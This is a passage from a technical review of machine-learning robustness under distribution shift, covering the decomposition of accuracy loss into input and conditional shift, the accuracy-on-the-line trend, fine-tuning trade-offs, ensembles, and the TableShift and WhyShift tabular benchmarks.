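Liu and colleagues apply the same idea in a measure called relative regret. They divide the source-trained model's error on the target by the lowest error that any model of the same type could achieve there, and subtract 1. If the best achievable accuracy is 0.73, A's relative regret is 0.30/0.27 − 1, or 11%, and B's is 0.34/0.27 − 1, or 26%. Liu and colleagues found that relative regret was small on several popular tabular benchmarks that use different demographic groups as source and target. A method can't improve transfer much on such benchmarks, because ordinary models already transfer well.

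The earlier examples show how the split works when the best predictors are known exactly. In the income and spending example, the full predictor's error rises from 0.50 to 2.50 when s² goes from 1 to 9. The best predictor for the new population has an error of 0.90, so 0.40 of the increase comes from a harder target and 1.60 from poor transfer. In the example with Y = X², the best straight line for each population has an error of 0.18 there, but the best line for the training population has an error of 0.50 in the other. Poor transfer accounts for the whole increase even though P(Y|X) is the same in both populations, so it does not prove conditional shift.

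The reference model needs enough labelled rows from the target. If it has far fewer than the source model had, R will be too low, and the source model will appear to transfer better than it does.

### Input shift and conditional shift

Different changes in the population can produce the same pair of scores. Suppose A is right for 90% of office workers and 60% of self-employed people. If two thirds of the training population are office workers, A's accuracy on that population is 0.80. In a new population with the proportions reversed, its accuracy is 0.70, although nothing has changed within either group. Its accuracy would also be 0.70 if the proportions stayed the same but it was right for only 80% of office workers and 50% of self-employed people.

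*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for telling such cases apart. It compares the two populations on a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to kinds of people common in both. The shared distribution is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of features x in the training and target populations.

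Let L₀(x) be the model's average loss for people with features x in the training population, and L₁(x) the same in the target population. E₀, E_S and E₁ denote averages over the features in the training, shared and target distributions. The increase in loss is then

$$E_1[L_1] - E_0[L_0] = \underbrace{E_S[L_0] - E_0[L_0]}_{\text{input shift}} + \underbrace{E_S[L_1 - L_0]}_{\text{conditional shift}} + \underbrace{E_1[L_1] - E_S[L_1]}_{\text{input shift}}$$

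The first term is large if people who were hard to predict in training become more common. The middle term is large if the model does worse for the same kinds of people. The last term is large if the model does badly for people who were rare or absent in training.

To estimate the terms, the analyst trains a second classifier to predict from the features which population a row came from. Rows in each population, training and target, get more weight the more they look like rows from the other. Averaging each population's losses with these weights gives its loss on the shared distribution.

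In the first case above, the shared distribution is half office workers and half self-employed. A's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75, stays there, and then drops to 0.70, so the terms are 5, 0 and 5 points. In the second case they are 0, 10 and 0.

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts employment from census data, trained in West Virginia with education deliberately left out. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7, so conditional shift, at 6.3 points, was the main cause. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment. When education was added and a new model was trained in West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland was 70%. In cases like this, a better feature set can improve robustness without any loss of ID accuracy.

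Feature learning can also turn one kind of shift into another. Cai and colleagues tested DANN, a method that learns features whose distribution looks the same in training and target data, on a set of satellite images. Under ordinary training, input shift in the learned features accounted for about 7.4 points of the loss and conditional shift for almost none. With DANN, input shift accounted for 1.7 points and conditional shift for 5.3. The total loss was about the same, and DANN was no more accurate on the target. An analyst who compares two constructed feature sets should therefore use the original columns as x for both, or the results will partly reflect different definitions of input shift.

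The method needs some overlap between the two populations, and its division between the two input terms is partly arbitrary. It applies to measures that average a loss over individual rows, such as accuracy, but not directly to F1. An average can also hide a large decline in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses this problem with a method that splits the loss into covariate and conditional parts, then looks for large declines in subgroups above a minimum size that an expert sets in advance.

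### Errors that distort comparisons

**F1 under label shift.** Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of high earners and 80% of everyone else, in both the training population and a new one. If high earners make up half of the training population, its macro-F1 is 0.80. If they make up only 10% of the new population, its macro-F1 falls to 0.66, although it separates the two groups as well as before and its accuracy is still 0.80.

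Adjusting for chance makes this worse. The constant predictor's macro-F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.47 as the common class grows, so the chance-adjusted ratio is only 0.40. It is better to report recall for each class, or to reweight the target rows so that each class has the same share as in training, which returns the score to 0.80.

**Averages of ratios.** A paper with several datasets can average the relative drops or compute one drop from the average scores. The two can give opposite rankings:

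| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average of the drops | Drop in the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.90 → 0.81 (10%) | 0.20 → 0.10 (50%) | 30% | 17% |
| Method D | 0.90 → 0.63 (30%) | 0.20 → 0.18 (10%) | 20% | 26% |

Averaging the drops gives each dataset equal weight, so a small absolute loss on a hard dataset counts heavily. Computing the drop from average scores gives more weight to datasets with high scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich average ratios, whereas Malarkkan and colleagues use average scores to compute the drops in their comparison of ID and OOD performance. Either method can be reasonable, but their results are not comparable with each other.

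Macro-F1 and 1-RAE have different baselines. A constant predictor scores 0 on 1-RAE but 0.387 on macro-F1 in the census income task. If both scores fall from 0.80 to 0.70 and the constant predictors' scores stay the same, the classifier loses 24% of its advantage over the constant predictor and the regression model loses 12.5%. 1-RAE also has no lower limit, so one very bad regression result can dominate an average. Malarkkan and colleagues average scores across seven classification and eight regression datasets, which makes a relative drop in those averages hard to interpret.

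**Missing error bars.** Uncertainty in either score makes their ratio uncertain. With 1,000 independent test rows from each population, the 95% interval for the relative drop is about 0% to 11% for B and about 8% to 17% for A. The chance-adjusted ratio is even less certain because it divides one small difference by another. B's value of 0.60 has an interval of about 0.26 to 0.94, even if the constant predictor's scores are known exactly.

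A and B may differ in robustness even though their intervals overlap, because both methods face the same test rows and some of the chance variation cancels out when an analyst compares them. Repeatedly resampling the rows and recomputing both drops each time accounts for this. But it captures only the variation from the choice of test rows, while a search with random exploration can also construct different features each time it runs. Malarkkan and colleagues give standard deviations for the ID and OOD scores in their main comparison, but not for the drops.

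**Models trained on different data.** A test set is in-distribution only for models trained on matching data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The out-of-distribution test was ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction of ImageNet's test set. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models did when a YFCC test set was used instead.

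This happens because models tend to score lower on an ID test that does not match their training data, so the line predicts a low OOD score that they easily exceed. Shi and colleagues solve this by predicting OOD accuracy from accuracy on both ID tests, which replaces the line with a plane. In another comparison, between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, this reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on one OOD test from 3.9 points to 0.6.

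Comparisons of feature searches have the same problem when only some of the searches use unlabelled test rows.

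## Image and language models: two accuracies that usually rise together

In the income example, the predictor with the lowest error in the training population made the largest errors after a big shift. Studies of image and language models have mostly found instead that models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Much of this evidence dates from 2021 and 2022, and researchers have since found conditions under which the relationship weakens or reverses.

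### The linear trend

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to large neural networks. They scored each on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then fitted a straight line to the converted accuracies. An R² of 1 means all the models lie exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
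| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from cameras in new places | 0.881 (pretrained models), 0.536 (others) |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

Pretrained models have already learned from another, usually larger dataset. On the wildlife photographs they followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

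Miller and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 and tested others early in training. These weaker models fell on the same line as the rest. Andreassen and colleagues give the coefficients of such a line for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, another new set of similar photographs. On that line, a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy would score 88% OOD, a loss of 7 points, and a model with 80% would score 66%, a loss of 14. If a method scored 80% on CIFAR-10 and lost only 5 points, training on less data or for less time would not explain its small loss.

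Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the features are scattered around the point yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. The shift moves the class centers to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the scatter by γ. The two accuracies then satisfy

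$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit conversion. The first term is the same line for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely the random direction aligns with the classifier's weights. With d features it is typically about β/(γσ√d), so it is nearly zero when d is in the thousands.

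The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. It also assumes that the scatter changes by the same factor in every direction, which may explain the poor fit for pixel noise. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Language models showed a similar trend. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The in-distribution test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 15 other datasets covered material such as news, product reviews and medical articles. Among models fine-tuned on SQuAD in the usual way, higher scores on SQuAD went with higher scores on the other datasets, and the trend was the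 same across architectures and sizes. Two training methods designed to improve robustness did not raise scores on the other datasets above this trend.

Models that answered without fine-tuning lay above the trend, whether or not their prompts included a few worked examples. But the best model prompted with examples scored more than ten points lower on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model and about the same on the other datasets, so its smaller drop in accuracy gave it no advantage on new data.

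### Attacks are a different case

An attacker violates the theory's main assumption by choosing the change after studying the model. Researchers argued early on that making a model robust to such adversarial perturbations lowers its ordinary accuracy. Suppose an object's outline identifies it in 90% of images and a faint texture does so in 99%, but an attacker can reverse the texture without visibly changing the image. A model that uses the texture is right on 99% of ordinary images but almost no attacked ones, while a model that uses only the outline is right on 90% of each.

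TRADES, a training method from 2019, splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but an attacker could push across the decision boundary. A weight in the training objective sets how much ordinary accuracy to give up to reduce that share.

The argument does not apply to natural shifts, such as a new hospital or a later year, because nobody chooses those changes to make a particular model fail. Training against attacks may not help with natural shifts either. The two robustness methods in the question-answering study both use ideas from adversarial training, which also lowered accuracy in Taori and colleagues' video-frame test.

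### What fine-tuning changes

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. In pretrained models it rose well above zero partway through and fell back toward zero by the end, while in networks trained from scratch it never rose much above zero. The amount left at the end depended on the test set; one model had none on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on two collections of more unusual images.

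Both accuracies were still rising as effective robustness faded, so this is not a trade-off between them. The fading does suggest that the models lost something useful from pretraining, but attempts to preserve it failed. In one experiment, Andreassen and colleagues mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. The network then retained 63% accuracy on its original task instead of 39%, but it kept no more of its effective robustness.

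Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They compared fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only a new output layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. The averages below cover six in-distribution and ten shifted test sets.

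| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

One dataset, on which models are trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings, makes the comparison less clear because linear probing scored higher there both in distribution and under shift. Without that dataset, linear probing scores 3.7 points lower in distribution and 5.0 points higher under shift.

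A small example shows how fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose a pretrained model turns two inputs into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a new output layer multiplies the feature by v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is 0 throughout the training data. Linear probing trains only v, which reaches 2, so the model is correct for every input.

Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and trains v, b₁ and b₂ together in very small steps. Since x₂ is 0 in every training example, b₂ never changes. Training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, whose product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But its prediction is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

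If linear probing comes first, v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning leaves b₁ unchanged. In a real network the pretrained features are imperfect, so fine-tuning still changes them, but less. On a set of animal photographs, the features changed about twenty times less when probing came first. Stopping fine-tuning early helped much less. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data itself to pick the stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

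This trade-off comes from the training procedure. In the small example, one function is right for both populations and a better procedure finds it, whereas no such function existed in the income example.

The trade-off does not always appear. With lower-quality pretrained features, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing both in distribution (96% against 92%) and under shift (71% against 66%). It was also more accurate on both when the shifted photographs closely resembled CIFAR-10. The two-step method did not always remove the trade-off. On satellite images, it was about five points more accurate than fine-tuning under shift but about five points less accurate in distribution.

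### Combining a standard and a robust model

An analyst who has one model with better ID accuracy and another with better OOD accuracy can also combine them. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. In a linear model this is the same as averaging the predictions f and g, and the effect on mean squared error is exact:

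$$\text{error}\Big(\frac{f+g}{2}\Big) = \frac{\text{error}(f) + \text{error}(g)}{2} - \frac{1}{4}E\big[(f-g)^2\big]$$

Averaging therefore helps most when the two models often disagree, and the average can beat both if their errors are similar in size. In the income example, averaging the X1-only predictor with the full predictor gives w = 0.25. This average has a lower error than either predictor at s² = 2, but a higher error than the X1-only predictor at s² = 9.

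The formula holds only roughly for neural networks, but pretrained and fine-tuned networks do seem to make different mistakes. Every ordinary model in Andreassen and colleagues' collection misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images. A pretrained network, stopped when its effective robustness peaked, classified 10% of those images correctly.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, average predictions instead of weights. Weight averaging needs two networks with the same architecture, and they point out that choosing the mixing weight may require OOD data. Their method has two steps:

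1. Rescale each model's confidence until it matches the model's accuracy on ID validation data, on average.
2. Average the two models' probabilities and choose the class with the highest result.

The first step keeps an overconfident model from determining the combined prediction whenever two models disagree. Suppose the standard model gives "waterbird" a probability of 99% and the robust model gives it 20%. The average is about 60%, so the combined prediction is "waterbird". If the standard model's 99% predictions are right only 70% of the time, rescaling lowers the 99% to 70%. The average is then 45%, and the combined prediction is no longer "waterbird".

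| Model | ID accuracy, natural shifts | OOD accuracy, 11 natural shifts | OOD accuracy, 3 reversed shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% | 61% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% | 83% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% | about 75% |

The ensemble beat both of its members on average across the natural shifts. It also did better than ensembles of two standard or two robust models, so the gain did not come merely from using two networks. Choosing the mixing weight to maximize ID accuracy gave an average OOD accuracy of 72.1% over all 14 shifts, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated ensemble.

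The last column covers datasets in which a shortcut learned in training predicts the wrong label after the shift. In one, waterbirds mostly appear against water in the training data but against land in the shifted data. The standard model has little effect on the ensemble's prediction when a shortcut disappears, so the robust model determines the result. But if the shortcut reverses, the standard model favors the wrong answer and lowers the ensemble's accuracy. The ensemble also needs twice the computation of a single model.

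### Real data where the trend reverses

Those three datasets have reversed shortcuts by design, so we can't tell from them whether ordinary data contains anything similar. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such cases in the tissue slides for which Miller and colleagues had found no clear line. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds. They also used a method that pushes models to rely on different features, in order to cover a wider range of models.

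For nearly every pretrained network, further training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. Among the more varied models, OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy at first and then fell. This pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the standard models with ten passes of training. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends because those studies sampled models this way.

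Using ordinary training methods, they also found inverse trends, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. Their theoretical explanation has the same structure as the income example.

If the best OOD accuracy comes before the best ID accuracy, selecting models by ID validation score will discard the most robust candidates. A feature search that keeps whatever raises the validation score does the same. However, Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse trends are. They also note that other methods, with built-in knowledge of the task, have exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy they had obtained on the tissue slides. The trade-off they found is therefore a limit of one type of model and may not be inherent to the task.

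Wrong labels can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The features that matter for the task indicate the correct label, so a model can memorize a wrong label only by using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but happen to distinguish that example. Each wrong label it memorizes adds some weight to these features.

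Many small weights on nuisance features may do little harm on ordinary test data but can cause errors under a shift. Suppose an image has a score of 1, where a positive score means the right class, and the model puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 nuisance features. If a shift moves every one of them by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score drops by 5 to −4, and the prediction becomes wrong. With ten such features, the score would drop only to 0.5. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version, in which the chance of an error under shift approaches 1 as the model uses more nuisance features.

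The shift must align with the nuisance weights for at least one class, whereas Miller and colleagues assume in their theory that it does not. More data can make the problem worse because it improves ID accuracy while adding more wrong labels to memorize.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, after adding label noise and an artificial link between region and label. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The trend was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker among networks that did not fit every noisy label, for example because training stopped early. The noise was severe, with a probability of 0.5, so the experiment is better evidence that the trend can reverse than that it is likely to do so in a typical dataset.

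### Subgroups and newer models

Across models, accuracy on a whole shifted test set can rise with in-distribution (ID) accuracy even while accuracy on most of that set falls. Suppose model P has an ID accuracy of 80% and model Q has 90%. On three quarters of the shifted data, P is right 70% of the time and Q 68%. On the remaining quarter, P is right 50% of the time and Q 70%. Q is more accurate on the shifted data overall (68.5% against 65%), although it is worse on three quarters of it.

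Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in standard benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and used some of them to find the shifted examples on which ID and OOD accuracy were most negatively correlated. They checked the correlation on models not used in the search.

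On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 for the full set of 71,433 images and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. The correlation was also negative for a subset containing about half of a set of online comments, and for one containing roughly a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs. On a set of sketches, the largest subset with a negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

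Because the search looks for negative correlations, the size of these subsets does not indicate how often an analyst would meet one by chance. But the search alone does not explain the subsets. For the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative when the search and the check used different families of networks, although its strength changed. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero among the images that models most often got wrong. The X-ray subset also had more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

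Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that the line appears because popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they should test. If so, the strong trends of 2021 partly reflect the choice of test sets. That choice also matters for methods that estimate OOD accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups carry strong spurious correlations.

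There is less evidence on newer models. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, without fine-tuning them. Even on the selected subsets, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have higher OOD accuracy, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness. The models had not trained specifically on either set, so both may count as out-of-distribution, or both may have been in the pretraining data, and it is often unclear what the ID score measures for such models.

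*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight vision-language models on three benchmarks. In pairs of models with accuracies within one point, the model whose intermediate steps better matched the visual evidence lost 4–7% less under shift. The sample is small, but the result suggests that ID accuracy alone does not determine how much a recent model loses under shift.

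## The TableShift benchmark: smaller gaps through lower in-distribution accuracy

The trends in image and language models may not hold for tables, where boosted trees are still hard to beat and important causes of the target are often not recorded. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) ran the first large comparison in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They concluded that ID and OOD accuracy rise together for tables too, and that robust methods reduce the shift gap by lowering ID accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy. The second conclusion depends on which tasks are included in the averages.

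### Fifteen tasks and nineteen methods

TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks drawn from surveys, hospital records, lending and education. Each task keeps one or more populations out of training. For example, the Income task holds out a region of the United States, and the ASSISTments task, predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly, holds out schools.

Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned boosted trees lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy under shift. When no split was the obvious choice, they used the one on which trees lost the most accuracy. This makes the benchmark demanding, but it also biases comparisons of gaps against trees.

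Nine of the 19 methods are ordinary ones: three versions of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a plain neural network and five networks designed for tables. The other ten aim at robustness. Four of these use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P)\le \rho} \; E_Q\big[\ell_\theta(X,Y)\big]$$

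P is the training distribution, Q is a reweighted version of it, D measures distance, and ℓ is the loss of the model with parameters θ. ρ sets how large a shift to guard against, as γ does in anchor regression. Group DRO, a variant, reweights only known groups, such as regions, and so minimises the loss in the worst group.

The remaining six are domain generalisation methods, which look for features or predictors that behave alike in several training populations.

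Gardner and colleagues gave every method 100 tuning trials per task and kept the trial with the highest accuracy on ID validation data. Under shift, the better of XGBoost and LightGBM lost between 1.25 points of accuracy (Income) and 34.49 points (ASSISTments). No method consistently beat the tree baselines. CatBoost did best overall, averaging 99.4% of the highest OOD accuracy achieved on each task. Group DRO averaged 96.2%, and the domain generalisation methods averaged 88% to 94%.

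Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because it mixes differences between methods with differences between tasks. A constant predictor, which ignores the features and always gives the more common answer in its training data, would be right for 98.8% of people in distribution and 92.5% out of distribution on the Sepsis task, but only 59.8% and 41.6% on Hypertension. Over the 15 tasks, the ID and OOD accuracies of these constant predictors have a correlation of 0.84.

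Comparisons within a task are better evidence, and they often show the same trend. On the Food Stamps task, where models predict whether a household receives food stamps, CatBoost had the highest OOD accuracy (82.5%) and tied for the highest ID accuracy (84.9%). A version of Group DRO that uses the two labels as its groups had the lowest accuracy on both, at 75.2% OOD and 77.1% ID.

### One missing task

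Only ten tasks have several training populations, which Group DRO and the domain generalisation methods need. Gardner and colleagues compared average accuracies on these ten. CatBoost averaged 86.2% in distribution and 79.4% out of distribution, and Group DRO 83.2% and 79.1%. In percentage points, the two-term identity gives

$$-0.3 = -3.0 + 2.7$$

Group DRO lost 2.7 points less under shift, but it started 3.0 points lower, so it ended slightly behind. Gardner and colleagues describe this pattern.

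The averages do not cover the same tasks, however. ASSISTments has more than 700 training schools, which made Group DRO and the domain generalisation methods impractical there. Their averages therefore leave out the task with by far the largest loss, about 35 points for trees and the plain network alike, while the averages for CatBoost and the plain network include it. Averaging the per-task results over the nine remaining tasks removes the difference:

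| Method | Published averages, ID → OOD | Gap | Same nine tasks, ID → OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 86.2 → 79.4 | −6.8 | 85.3 → 81.8 | −3.5 |
| Plain network | 84.5 → 77.4 | −7.1 | 83.5 → 79.5 | −4.0 |
| DRO | 84.3 → 77.3 | −7.0 | 83.3 → 79.4 | −3.9 |
| Group DRO | 83.2 → 79.1 | −4.1 | 83.2 → 79.1 | −4.1 |
| CORAL (domain generalisation) | 82.4 → 77.7 | −4.7 | 82.4 → 77.7 | −4.7 |
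| VREx (domain generalisation) | 78.6 → 72.0 | −6.6 | 78.6 → 72.0 | −6.6 |
| Constant predictor | – | – | 78.9 → 72.5 | −6.4 |

On the same nine tasks, Group DRO's in-distribution accuracy is 2.0 points lower than CatBoost's, and it loses 0.6 points more under shift, so its out-of-distribution accuracy is 2.6 points lower (−2.6 = −2.0 − 0.6).

The plain network is the fairer comparison, because Gardner and colleagues trained the robust methods on networks of that kind. Group DRO is 0.3 points below it in distribution and 0.4 points below under shift. Of the ten robust methods, only two have a smaller average gap than the plain network, by 0.1 and 0.2 points. Differences this small mean little, because the plain network's accuracy under shift changed by up to 1.5 points on a single task when Gardner and colleagues repeated the tuning with other random seeds.

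As Gardner and colleagues report, the robust methods mostly had lower in-distribution accuracy. But when compared on the same tasks, they gained almost no robustness and were somewhat less accurate in both populations, so the results are poor evidence for a trade-off in either direction.

Underfitting tends to increase the gap in TableShift. The constant predictor loses 6.4 points on the nine tasks, more than CatBoost or the plain network, because the majority answer in training is less common in every held-out population. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between training populations, averages slightly below the constant predictor on both tests. On Food Stamps, its two accuracies equal the constant predictor's to three digits.

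### Did the robust methods get a fair test?

Gardner and colleagues also tried Group DRO, a robust loss, with three stronger networks designed for tables. Across five tasks, they found little or no evidence that it reduces the gap of these networks. With all three, OOD accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.4 points on College Scorecard, which holds out types of college, and rose by 0.3 to 1.1 points on Voting.

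The choice of settings is a more serious concern, because selection on ID validation data may have discarded the most robust of a method's 100 trials. The HELOC task, about the repayment of home equity loans, shows how much OOD accuracy this could lose. The label that is less common in training makes up 25.5% of the ID test data and 56.9% of the OOD data. Eight of the twelve methods had the same accuracies as a constant predictor of the more common label, 74.5% ID and 43.1% OOD, while CatBoost had 72.7% and 58.2%.

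The constant predictor has higher ID accuracy than CatBoost, but it classifies only five more people correctly in an ID test set of just 278. CatBoost is 15 points more accurate on the 6,914 people in the OOD test set. XGBoost was among the eight, so this way of choosing settings can hurt ordinary methods too.

Liu and colleagues tested how the rule for choosing a model's settings affects income prediction, with California as the source and Puerto Rico as the target. Choosing settings on a validation set from Puerto Rico clearly improved both DRO methods and tree ensembles. Three rules that used only Californian data, including one based on the worst subgroup, gave similar results to one another. A small labelled sample from the target may therefore help more than a robust loss.

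*Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (Gardner, 2024) compares overall accuracy with accuracy in the worst-off demographic subgroup on eight datasets. Boosted trees did about as well as the best robust methods, and sometimes better. The robust methods were also more sensitive to their settings, so they are at a disadvantage when tuning trials are limited.

### How much label shift explains

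TableShift's gaps are larger where the label proportions change more. Gardner and colleagues measured this label shift as the squared difference between the two populations' shares of positive labels, and found a correlation of about 0.7 between it and the size of the gap. They calculated that a regression on ID accuracy and label shift explained about 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy.

For CatBoost's 15 results, an ordinary regression on the same two quantities explains only about 74% of the variance, compared with the published 99%. R² reaches 99% if the regression's errors are compared with those from predicting an accuracy of zero everywhere, rather than the average accuracy. Some software calculates R² this way when a regression has no intercept, which may explain the published figure.

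Changes in label proportions also leave much of the accuracy loss on individual tasks unexplained. In the Public Health Insurance task, the share of positive labels rises from 22% to 64%, and CatBoost loses 12 points of accuracy. In ASSISTments, the share changes less, from 70% to 44%, but CatBoost loses 36 points. The methods designed for label shift did not remove the gaps and often lowered accuracy on both tests.

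Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and conditional shift, but their measure of conditional shift was unlikely to detect one. It compares a trained network's internal activations in the two populations. Those activations depend only on the features, so they would be the same in both populations if only P(Y|X) differed.

### WhyShift: when the relation between features and target changes

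Liu and colleagues used the decomposition by Cai and colleagues, which does compare losses for similar people in both populations. Their benchmark, WhyShift, covers five datasets from the US census and traffic records. Conditional shift caused over half of the drop in 87% of the 169 population pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. They suggest that missing features are the reason.

For seven pairs, Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and fitted a line to the resulting ID and OOD accuracies. The loss in the table is for the best XGBoost model.

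| Training → test population | Loss (points) | Share from conditional shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trip length, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
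| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits well only in the last two cases, where changes in the features caused most of the loss. Liu and colleagues created the last case by resampling Californians by age.

They argue that under strong conditional shift, a model may have to do worse on one distribution to do well on another. The income and spending example has this structure, but their results don't establish that it is common. A low R² means that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy poorly, whereas a trade-off would require the best OOD models to have lower ID accuracy. In six of the seven cases, tree ensembles had competitive OOD accuracy even though their accuracy fell at least as much from ID to OOD data as other methods' did. This suggests that their advantage came from better ID accuracy.

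The trade-off can also disappear when the feature set improves. Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose chances of a high income differed most between California and Puerto Rico, and found many college graduates in management, business and education. Since such jobs depend on communication, they added a census column on English proficiency. The XGBoost model's drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico then shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, while its accuracy in California stayed at about 81.5%.

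The same column gave no significant improvement in South Dakota, so its benefit was specific to the target. The column also came from outside the original table, so an automated search that only combines existing columns could at best have approximated it, for example from place of birth.

### Tabular foundation models

Since these benchmarks appeared, tabular foundation models have become competitive with boosted trees. These networks are pretrained on many tables, often synthetic. They take the labelled training rows as part of their input and predict new rows without further training.

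Early results under shift favored tree-based models. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared TabPFN v2, a tabular foundation model, with six other models on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. Across four performance measures, CatBoost had a mean rank of 2.0, XGBoost 2.25 and TabPFN v2 4.25. TabPFN v2 came closer to XGBoost under covariate shift than under conditional shift.

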